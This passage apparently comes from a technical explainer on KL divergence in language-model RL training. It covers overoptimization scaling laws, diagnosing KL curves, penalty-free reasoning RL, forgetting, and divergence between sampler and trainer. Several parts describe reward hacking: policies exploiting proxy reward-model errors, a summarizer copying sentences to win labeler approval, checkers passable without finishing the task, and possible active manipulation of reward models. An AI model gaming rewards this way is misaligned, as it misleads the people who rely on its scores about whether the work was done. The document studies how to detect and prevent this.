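This result conflicts with *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given KL. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gap between proxy and gold reward at a given KL was larger with a penalty. They warn that the finding could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and it comes from one policy size and one proxy size, so it may not hold in general. Stopping early is also useful when there are no gold scores for choosing the stopping point.

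### Later tests of the curves

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) reuses the gold-model design and describes the same pattern, in which gold reward rises for a while and then often falls.

True reward doesn't always decline, though. If the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant, it gives every response the wrong score but ranks them correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives this example and cites theoretical work in which true reward can also fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

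The exact formula for RL has weaker support than the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on direct preference optimization and similar methods. With GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward, the formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in √KL, the form Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as the formula. Data of this kind can support using √KL as the axis without determining which function of √KL is correct.

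Gao and colleagues had also predicted the effect of retraining the reward model on fresh responses during a run. If the run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, and a and b stay constant, final gold reward rises by b · d · log k. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated retraining with a gold model. Over-optimization shrank with each round, and the gains began to level off after three. Although the experiment doesn't confirm the formula, the results agree with it in direction. The formula also predicts some levelling off, since log k grows by 0.69 from one stage to two but only by 0.29 from three to four.

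The closest recent test is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who asked how the best attainable gold reward depends on the number of comparisons, M. They prove that if gold rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min(KL, log(1 + 2pM))),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit is the √KL relation, now for gold reward. The second applies because M comparisons contain only so much information about which responses are good. Once KL exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further drift can't raise the limit.

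Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on them. They applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192 (a KL divergence of about 8 nats), and recorded the peak gold reward. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. Log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels, but √log M fit better for the larger proxies with exact labels. Either way, more data helps slowly, since √log M grows by only 40% when M rises from 600 to 300,000.

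These results support the link between gold reward and the amount of preference data, but they don't test RL, because Aouad and colleagues trained no policies. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of the reference's own responses that imitates the ideal penalized policy. The theorem also doesn't predict a decline in gold reward. In its construction, the proxy is the best possible estimate of gold reward from the data, so optimizing it harder never lowers gold reward on average. The decline in Gao and colleagues' curves requires a proxy that is systematically wrong.

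It also seems unsafe to reuse one model's KL limit for another. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, comparing a KL penalty with an entropy bonus that uses no reference policy. They measured quality by how often GPT-4o-mini preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries. With the entropy bonus, the 2.8-billion-parameter model failed to beat its starting point at either learning rate tried, while the smaller and larger models trained stably at the higher rate. They conclude that the usable amount of KL varies with model size. They ran one seed per setting, so chance may explain some of the odd pattern, but the result is a reason not to rely on Gao and colleagues' finding that two policy sizes peaked at nearly the same KL.

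### Why equal KL does not mean equal change

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, RL needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve gold reward and to over-optimize the learned reward model. They conclude that KL should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods.

The derivation of the best-of-n formula explains part of the difference. Best-of-n changes the probability of a response only according to its reward rank, so none of its KL comes from changes that don't affect the reward. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-64 gains about 2.34 standard deviations at 3.17 nats, and the most any policy could gain at that KL is 2.52. An RL policy at 3.17 nats might gain almost as much, or most of its KL might come from changes in wording that don't affect the reward.

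Best-of-n also can't make any response more than n times as probable as it is under the reference, because the density n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n. If a harmful output has a probability of one in a million under the reference, best-of-64 produces it with a probability of at most 64 in a million. RL has no such limit, and a policy with the same KL of 3.17 nats could produce that output 27% of the time.

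When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead of KL, RL and best-of-n sampling looked much more alike. RL had a larger gap between proxy and gold reward at first, but reached a higher peak gold reward. Proxy reward may therefore be a better horizontal axis than KL for comparing methods, provided they use the same proxy.

### KL and reward rising together

A working run usually has this shape, but so does a run whose gold score has already peaked. Gao and colleagues' unpenalized PPO runs show both stages, with no visible change in the KL curve between them. Telling the stages apart requires a score that training doesn't optimize, measured at several checkpoints.

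A second reward model is an easy way to get such a score. Bai and colleagues split the preference data in half and trained a reward model on each half, in a test that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces. They trained the policy against one model and scored it with the other. If the training score keeps rising while the test score levels off or falls, the policy is exploiting errors specific to the first model. The test misses errors that both models share, and shared errors are likely when the same labelers supplied both halves.

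Fresh human judgments can miss shared errors too. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The model was copying whole sentences from the posts, and the researchers suspect that the labelers used copying as a quick check for accuracy. The researchers found the problem by measuring how much of the text was new, which neither the reward nor more votes from the same labelers would have shown.

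In another run by Ziegler and colleagues, a bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the worst-rated text while still keeping it close to natural language. The model soon continued any passage with fluent, sexually explicit text, and they noticed only after training had finished. KL is badly suited to catching this kind of failure, because the constraint still worked and the KL could have looked ordinary. Reading a few samples would have exposed the bug at once.

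Some developers use a fixed KL limit instead of a second score. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) discarded runs that ended above 20 nats, because high KL had coincided with repetitive text that exploited the reward. This limit is sensible for similar runs on the same task, but it doesn't generalize, because KL depends on response length and the KL at which the gold reward peaks depends on the reward model.

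KL can also fall during training. In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), KL overshot and then fell under ordinary RLHF, so the curve of reward against KL hooks back. A rule that stops training when KL first reaches a limit would have stopped such a run too early. If a controller adjusts β during the run, a plot of β shows whether a weakened penalty could have caused the overshoot.

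### KL rising while reward is flat

The plotted reward may already include the KL penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, and the reward model's score rises from 1 to 2 while KL rises from 5 to 15 nats. The penalized reward is 0.5 at both points, so its curve is flat even though the policy has learned to score higher. Logging the raw score, the KL and β separately makes these changes visible.

If the raw score is flat as well, the policy is changing in ways the reward model doesn't register. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can move in directions unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without changing either the proxy or the gold reward. A learning rate that is too high can cause this, as can noise from a badly placed penalty.

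The most useful second measurement here is the spread of reward among several responses to the same prompt. If the spread has shrunk almost to zero, the reward model is giving the policy's responses nearly the same score, and the remaining drift has little to do with reward. A wide spread means better-scoring responses are available but the optimizer isn't making them more common, so the learning rate and the gradient code are worth checking. Mean response length is also useful to measure, since longer responses alone can raise the total KL.

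### A sudden jump in KL

Published RLHF runs with a clear sudden jump in KL are hard to find, so this interpretation is based on how KL is measured and how the optimizer works. A jump can be a measurement artefact caused, for example, by a rare response with a very large k3 value or a change in the sampler's settings. It can also be real, if one update was too large or the policy found a much easier way to earn reward.

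To separate these cases, one can load the checkpoints from just before and just after the jump, generate new responses to the same prompts with the same settings, and compute k1 for both. If the two KLs are close, the fault was in the logged batch. If the later KL is much higher, the policy itself moved, and comparing the proxy reward with an independent score helps identify the cause. A damaging update usually lowers both, while an exploit makes the proxy reward jump without a matching rise in the independent score.

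Gao and colleagues consider it plausible that more capable systems will actively manipulate a reward model, causing abrupt changes that would break their smooth curves. Their models were too weak to test this. A smooth curve up to 20 nats is therefore limited evidence that it will stay smooth up to 40.

### KL near zero

A KL that stays near zero while reward is flat usually means the policy is hardly learning. The cause can be a tiny learning rate, a large β, or the reward model. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient of the RLHF objective vanishes when the reward varies little among a policy's responses to the same prompt. Its bound on the size of the gradient falls with the cube root of the variance of the reward across those responses. A reward model that ranks every response correctly can still cause this problem if it gives them all nearly the same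 score.

One can test this explanation by measuring, before training, how much the raw reward varies across the reference policy's responses to the same prompt. The penalized reward is unsuitable for this test later in the run, because at the optimum the penalty exactly offsets every difference in reward, so its values for a prompt also have no spread. If the initial spread in raw reward is adequate, a short run with β = 0 can separate the other two causes. If KL now rises, the penalty was probably holding it down; if it stays near zero, the likely cause is the learning rate or a fault in the update. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a KL penalty limits how much the policy can learn.

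A low KL with a rising reward can be a good result. Çağatan and Akgün's 6.9-billion-parameter model trained stably with a KL penalty and reached only a small KL. But a rare response with an extreme reward can produce the same two curves, as in Catastrophic Goodhart, so the mean reward should be compared with the median. If the mean has risen and the median hasn't, the gain comes from a minority of responses, which are the ones to read.

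## KL curves in reasoning RL

The main argument for a KL penalty is weaker in reasoning RL, where a program checks the answers, and many recipes since 2025 have set the penalty coefficient β to zero. KL curves from these runs show how far training moves a policy from the reference without the penalty.

### Why many recipes dropped the penalty

DAPO, a recipe that ByteDance released in 2025, leaves out the KL term because a model that learns to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point. Dr. GRPO, a revision of GRPO from the same year, gives two other reasons for leaving it out: a rule-based checker stays accurate when the policy drifts, and training without a reference policy saves memory and computation. The practice has continued in 2026. According to Lambert, the developers of the open model GLM-5 removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and the Kimi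 models from K2 to K3 use neither a penalty nor a reference policy.

The KL penalty grows with response length when the program subtracts β times the total KL from the reward. A long response with a total KL of 80 nats loses 4 points at β = 0.05, while a correct answer earns only 1. At β = 0.001, the same response loses 0.08. The experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which a higher β hurt performance, also support dropping the penalty.

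The argument from the checker depends on the checker being reliable. In *TMAX*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) built about 14,600 tasks for training models to work in a computer terminal, each with a program that tests the result. GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed the tasks and judged 76% of the checkers too weak, meaning that a model could pass without finishing the task. Repairing the tasks and dropping those they could not repair raised the trained model's score on Terminal-Bench Lite from 59.8% to 65.6%. A KL penalty might have slowed the policy's discovery of such shortcuts, but it would also have slowed learning to complete the tasks, so fixing the checkers seems the better remedy.

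Some developers kept a small KL penalty. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained without human demonstrations, used β = 0.001. According to Lambert, the Allen Institute for AI's training library, Open-instruct, includes the penalty in the loss with a fixed default β of 0.05.

*Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning Can Suffice for Long-Horizon Interactive Agents* (2026) gives a reason to keep some anchor. Interactive environments have a limited number of tasks that a program can check, so training repeats them many times. The policy then loses entropy and stops exploring, at a point when few tasks still produce a mix of successes and failures to learn from. The paper describes instability late in training as the visible symptom.

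Removing the reference policy also removes the KL curve, unless the developer measures KL separately. The developer can still compute it later by loading saved checkpoints, generating new responses from each and scoring them under the starting model. This takes little compute compared with training, but it misses anything that happened between checkpoints.

### A logged run at β = 0

In the OLMo-2-7B run from Lambert's lecture, which used GRPO, the KL rose and then wandered while the reward climbed. It may seem odd that the KL stopped climbing without a penalty. Part of the explanation could be that a right-or-wrong reward requires only a limited amount of KL. Suppose the reference solves a prompt with probability p and the policy solves it with probability a. The KL for that prompt must then be at least

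a · log(a/p) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − p)).

A policy that always answers a prompt correctly has a KL divergence to the reference of at least −log p, where p is the reference's probability of answering correctly. It reaches this minimum if it keeps the reference's relative probabilities among correct responses.

| Reference's success rate | Least KL for 90% success | Least KL for 100% success |
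|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 2.30 |
| 1% | 3.82 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 5.89 | 6.91 |

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that under idealized conditions, policy-gradient training with such a reward converges to the fully correct policy with the least KL to the starting point. They note that neural networks do not meet one of the conditions, so a real run may end at a higher KL.

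The table still helps in reading a log. If the total KL is 80 nats and the reference already solved 10% of the prompts, the reward accounts for about 2 of those nats. The rest comes from changes the task did not require, such as longer responses, a different style or a narrower choice of methods. Some of these changes may have helped the policy find correct answers, so the excess isn't necessarily waste. The comparison needs the total KL per response, because a per-token mean would make almost any run look efficient. Success rates averaged over all prompts can be used for p and a, since averaging can only make the calculated minimum too low.

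The wandering part of the curve is harder to interpret. The policy may be moving among equally successful ways of answering, or a change in response length may be changing the total KL. As with a flat curve under a controller, the KL between two checkpoints from that part of the run shows whether the policy is still changing. The shape of the KL curve alone does not show that a run is going well, because a failed run with falling reward could have the same rise and wandering.

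### A small penalty in TMax

TMax, Ivison and colleagues' recipe for training terminal agents, uses no KL penalty (β = 0). In each episode, the model runs commands and reads their output for up to 64 steps, and it earns a reward only from the final check. Lambert, a co-author, says in his lecture that a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward.

He gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to judge the trade-off. The result is plausible, but the penalty's ideal optimum does not explain the loss of reward. At β = 0.05 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of success by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Even if the reference solved a task once in a million attempts, the optimal policy would solve it 99.8% of the time. A small penalty therefore barely lowers the final reward of an ideal run. It can still slow a real run, because it also discourages the incidental changes that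 make up most of the KL. If the program puts k3 in the loss, the optimum changes, and the policy keeps a failure rate of up to about 5% at this β.

A KL penalty can make a collapse milder without preventing it. The penalty pulls a broken policy back towards fluent text, which limits how bad its output becomes, but whatever broke the policy may remain.

TMax runs often collapsed after 300 steps. Ivison and colleagues made them more stable through changes that didn't involve the reference policy. They computed the model's final layer in 32-bit precision, which reduced the gap between the sampler's and the trainer's probabilities. They also raised the number of attempts per task from 8 to 32 and made the simulated computers more reliable. To their surprise, reducing noise from this infrastructure could determine whether a run collapsed at 300 steps or trained smoothly to 1,000.

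Training without a penalty did not cause obvious damage elsewhere. The 9-billion-parameter model improved from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. With the same terminal tools, it also improved from 46.2% to 55.3% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs to fix, and from 72.2% to 93.3% on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. This is good evidence that the training generalized, but all three tests reward skilful use of a terminal, so they would not detect a loss of other abilities, such as factual knowledge or conversation.

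### Reference resets

Some developers periodically replace the reference with a recent copy of the policy, which is a compromise between keeping a fixed reference and having none. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps when training DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The aim was to let the policy explore further from its starting point while still limiting how far it could move between replacements.

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA recipe for unusually long training runs, resets the reference policy when performance on held-out problems stalls or drops, rather than at a fixed interval. Each reset also clears the optimizer's state. The resets are meant to keep the KL term from gradually dominating the loss, which would nearly stop the policy from changing.

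A reset does more than restart the curve, because it also weakens the penalty over the long run. If training reaches its optimum before each reset, the first stage multiplies the reference by exp(reward/β), and the second stage multiplies the result by the same factor again. After k stages the policy is

π(y) ∝ ref(y) · exp(k · reward(y)/β).

This is the optimum of a single run from the original reference with β divided by k. In the earlier three-token example, the original reference is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), token A earns a reward of 1 and β = 1.

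| Stage | Probability of A at the end | KL to the current reference | KL to the original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The distance from the original model keeps growing throughout the run, but the logged KL starts each stage at zero and reaches a lower peak every time, so the run appears to be settling down. The three peaks add up to 0.21 nats, less than half of the true total.

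The sum can be too high as well. For normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, moving the mean by 1 unit gives a KL of 0.5 nats. Four such moves in the same direction end 8 nats from the start, four at right angles to each other end 2 nats away, and two forward and two back return to the start, at 0 nats. The logged peaks are 0.5 nats in every case, so they don't determine the total drift.

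The solution is to keep the original model and log the KL to it as a second curve. Measuring it every hundred steps, with fresh responses to a fixed set of prompts, is enough to follow slow drift. The training log should also mark each reset, because otherwise a reader could think the drop to zero means the policy returned to its starting point. The moving reference that Zhang and Ba used has the same effect as resets but without visible drops, because it follows the policy continuously.

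### KL and forgetting

Total drift matters more when it predicts what a model has lost, as it did in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues. They compared how much of its earlier ability a model forgets when it learns a new task with RL and with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce given answers.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on math questions, chemistry questions and tool use. The RL runs used GRPO with a reward for success and no KL penalty. For SFT on the math questions, they used correct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. They also trained a robot-control model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

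For each task and method, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best tradeoffs between new and old abilities. Performance on the old benchmarks hardly changed as RL improved the new skill, while SFT's gains on the new task came with substantial forgetting, most clearly in math.

They needed far more runs to find out what predicts forgetting than was practical with language models, so they built a small test from two image sets, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. A three-layer network first learned both, then trained only on telling even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many different policies could be fully accurate. Using about 500 runs and checkpoints per method, they fitted a quadratic curve to predict the loss of accuracy on clothing from each candidate measure.

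| Measure | Share of variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in the network's weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in its internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve, so the amount of KL mattered more than the method that produced it. Shenfeld and colleagues also worked out which labels would give full accuracy at the smallest KL and trained a network on them with SFT. That network forgot even less than the RL networks, which supports the same conclusion.

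Lambert quotes the R² of 0.96 as the result for forgetting in general, but it comes from the small image network. In the language-model runs R² was 0.71, and Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates of KL and accuracy. The relationship is still strong, but the fit covers SFT and RL together, and much of the variation is between SFT models that drifted far and forgot a lot and RL models that forgot little. The fit gives less reason to expect that small differences in KL between two RL runs, or between two points in one run, will predict which has forgotten more.

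### Why on-policy training forgets less

Shenfeld and colleagues also tested which feature of RL keeps the KL small. RL differs from SFT by training on the policy's own responses and by lowering the probability of wrong ones. They compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| Method | Policy's own responses | Learns from wrong responses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Yes | Little forgetting, small KL |
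| Training on correct samples only | Yes | No | Similar to GRPO |
| SFT | No | No | More forgetting, larger KL |
| SimPO | No | Yes | Similar to SFT |

SimPO learns from pairs of good and bad responses, which in this test came from other models. The pattern clearly suggests that the source of the responses explains the difference in forgetting. This contradicts Lai and colleagues, who agreed in the same year that RL forgets less but attributed this to learning from wrong responses. The test covers only one model and one task, so wrong responses could still play a role elsewhere.

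Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) independently reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They found that REINFORCE, a simpler RL algorithm, resisted forgetting as well as GRPO did. SFT on responses from the initial policy caused severe forgetting, but generating new responses at the start of each epoch reduced it. SFT on responses collected during an RL run also reduced forgetting. This fits with Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that an image network trained on the outputs of an RL-trained teacher forgot no more than the teacher did.

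SFT can move a model far from the initial policy even when it trains only on that policy's own correct responses. These responses are a sample from the distribution that reaches full accuracy at the smallest KL, so a model that learned this distribution perfectly would drift very little. But repeated training on a finite set of responses makes those particular responses more probable, and the model moves past the distribution they came from. One therefore has to measure the KL of the trained model rather than infer it from the training data.

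*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reconciles these results with the fact that SFT minimizes a forward KL, which is mass-covering. SFT covers the distribution of the training data, which may have little in common with the model's earlier behaviour, so mass-covering need not preserve more of what the model could do. Lambert adds that the usual intuition about the two KL directions assumes a policy with a single peak. A language model has many, and RL can raise one while leaving the others where they are.

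### The direction that training logs leave out

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting is the forward KL, KL(ref‖π), measured on prompts from the new task. Training logs usually show KL on those same prompts, but in the reverse direction, KL(π‖ref). In the paper's image test, the reverse KL predicted forgetting almost as well, with an R² of 0.93 compared with 0.96 for the forward KL. They did not report the same comparison for language models.

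The two directions of KL divergence can have very different values in reasoning RL. Suppose the reference solves a prompt 25% of the time, and the policy keeps the reference's relative probabilities among correct responses and among incorrect ones.

| Policy's failure rate | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| 1% | 1.32 | 2.89 |
| One in a million | 1.39 | 9.80 |

Reducing failures from 1% to one in a million adds almost 7 nats of forward KL but only 0.07 of reverse KL, and it is hard to see why this would make the model forget much about other subjects. So forward KL cannot predict forgetting exactly either. *RL's Razor* also leaves a gap between its theory and its experiments, because it proves that RL finds the solution with the least reverse KL but finds that forward KL is the best predictor of forgetting.

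Developers can apply this result by estimating the forward KL from a fixed set of reference responses to the training prompts. A few benchmarks of older abilities test forgetting more directly, so forward KL is most useful between benchmark runs or for abilities that no benchmark covers. Shenfeld and colleagues say that they cannot explain why drift on one task disrupts others, and that nobody knows whether the relationship holds for the largest models.

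### Divergence between sampler and trainer

Lambert argues that in recent training for tool use, drift from the sampler is a more serious problem than drift from the initial model. He attributes the sampler drift to episodes of more than 20 turns, along with stale weights and engine mismatch. He reports that instability in TMax grew once episodes passed 10 turns and was absent below 5.

The estimators from the earlier sections measure this divergence too. Let μ be the sampler's distribution and π the trainer's current policy, and write w = π/μ for the ratio at a sampled token. Then

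k1 = −log w  and  k3 = w − 1 − log w

both estimate KL(μ‖π). Since the tokens really do come from μ, these estimates need no importance weights, unlike KL to the reference on the same batch, provided that the sampler reports the probabilities it drew from.

The KL to the reference and the KL between sampler and trainer can change independently. After a long run with matched engines and fresh weights, the KL to the reference may be large while the KL between sampler and trainer is zero. At the first step of a run with a faulty engine, the KL to the reference is zero while the KL between sampler and trainer may be large. The two should also be judged on different scales. A KL to the reference of 0.01 nats per token is unremarkable in a long run, but a KL of 0.001 nats per token between sampler and trainer would leave almost no useful samples after importance weighting 8,000-token responses,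 as the effective sample size in the earlier example shows.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why the sampler matters. The optimizer uses responses generated by μ to estimate how much an update will improve the reward. The paper proves that the true improvement can fall short of this estimate by at most four times the largest possible reward, multiplied by the total variation between μ and π summed over the tokens of a response. The reference policy does not appear in this bound.

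The bound is much too strict to use as a practical limit. With a maximum reward of 1 and an average total variation of 0.0001 per token, it allows a shortfall of 3.2 for an 8,000-token response, which is more than the reward can change. The theory identifies the quantity to control but doesn't give a useful threshold for it.

### Clipping ratios and masking by divergence

PPO and GRPO limit the gap between μ and π by clipping. Once a token's w leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further in the same direction no longer improves the objective. Qi and colleagues argue that w is a poor measure of how much the distribution has changed. The total variation at a position is half the average of |w − 1| over tokens sampled from μ, so clipping relies on a single noisy sample of that average.

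Two of their examples of the problem are a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and a common token whose probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80. The divergences in the table treat all tokens other than the sampled one as a single outcome.

| Quantity | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio w | 100 | 0.81 |
| k3 when the token appears | 94 | 0.02 |
| Total variation | 0.010 | 0.19 |
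| KL(μ‖π) | 0.009 | 0.18 |
| Clipping at 0.8 to 1.2 | Stops the update | Allows it |
| Masking at a total variation of 0.1 | Allows it | Stops it |

The common token's change is about twenty times as large as the rare token's by either divergence, yet only the rare token triggers clipping. The k3 values for single tokens are just as misleading. They are correct on average because the sampler draws the rare token only once in 10,000 positions, but the maximum k3 in a batch mostly reflects which rare tokens happened to appear.

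Qi and colleagues propose Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), which uses the divergence instead of the ratio to decide which tokens to exclude. According to *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026), DPPO removes a token's gradient only if the divergence at its position exceeds a threshold and the update would push the token's probability further from the sampler's. To save memory, DPPO approximates the divergence using either the sampled token alone, as in the table, or the most probable tokens. Ivison and colleagues used the sampled-token version in TMax, with a threshold of 0.1, after it was more stable than GRPO in pilot runs.

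In tests with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, Qi and colleagues report that DPPO trained more stably than GRPO and scored higher on AIME problems. Lambert says that GLM-5 and Kimi K3 use related rules, which also remove gradients for tokens whose probabilities differ too much between sampler and trainer. These methods now do part of what the KL penalty once did, but they restrict only individual updates, so many small updates can still move the policy far from the reference.

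A mask stops the gradient from some tokens but leaves them in the batch, so the logged divergence can stay high while training is stable. The fraction of masked tokens is worth plotting next to the divergence, because a rising fraction means the run is discarding a growing share of its data.

### Warnings before a collapse

The available evidence on the two signals is indirect, but it favours the divergence between sampler and trainer. A direct test would log both signals through many runs, including some that collapse, and compare when each one leaves its normal range.

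Ivison and colleagues plotted the largest difference between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities during the first 100 steps of training. For Qwen 3.5 9B, the difference spiked often when the final layer used ordinary precision and much less when it used 32-bit precision. Their unstable runs tended to collapse after step 300, so such spikes could be a warning sign hundreds of steps in advance, although they are a poor guide to whether or when a run will collapse. Qwen 3 8B showed no large spikes even at ordinary precision, so a level that is normal for one model may be alarming for another.

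This signal can also fail, as it did in the earlier vLLM run where k1 and k3 stayed nearly flat while reward collapsed. The measurement works only with the probabilities the sampler used, not ones the trainer recomputed. Even then, it can't detect every cause of collapse. For example, unreliable simulated computers can lead to wrong rewards for good responses even when both engines compute the same probabilities for those responses.

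KL to the reference is also an imperfect early warning, because it rises in healthy runs too, as it did in the OLMo run while the policy was learning. A threshold low enough to catch a failing run early would probably stop many good ones. The normal level also changes with response length and how much the policy has to learn.

The KL can rise before the reward noticeably falls when the text starts to break down. Suppose one response in a hundred turns into 1,000 tokens of nonsense, with an average log-ratio of 10 nats per token. The mean total KL then rises by 100 nats, while the reward falls by at most 0.01. In a batch of 512 responses, about five would be nonsense, and they would stand out in the KL long before anyone noticed the change in reward. The rise in KL comes before the visible collapse but after its cause, because the policy has already begun to fail.

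Some failures barely raise the KL. Repetitive text can be quite probable under the reference once it has started, as the silent conversations were in the experiment by Cohen and colleagues. A loss of variety can also be hard to see in the KL. The two policies in the earlier controller example have the same KL to a reference whose entropy is 1.03 nats, but one has an entropy of 0.80 nats and the other 1.00. Entropy measures a loss of exploration directly, and so does the share of tasks on which the policy's attempts still include both successes and failures.

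For a run without a penalty, the divergence between sampler and trainer therefore seems better to watch at every step. KL to the original model is more useful over hundreds of steps. If it rises well beyond what the improvement in success rate requires, that is a reason to read samples and test older abilities. A sudden jump deserves immediate attention, but by then the last good checkpoint may be from many steps earlier.
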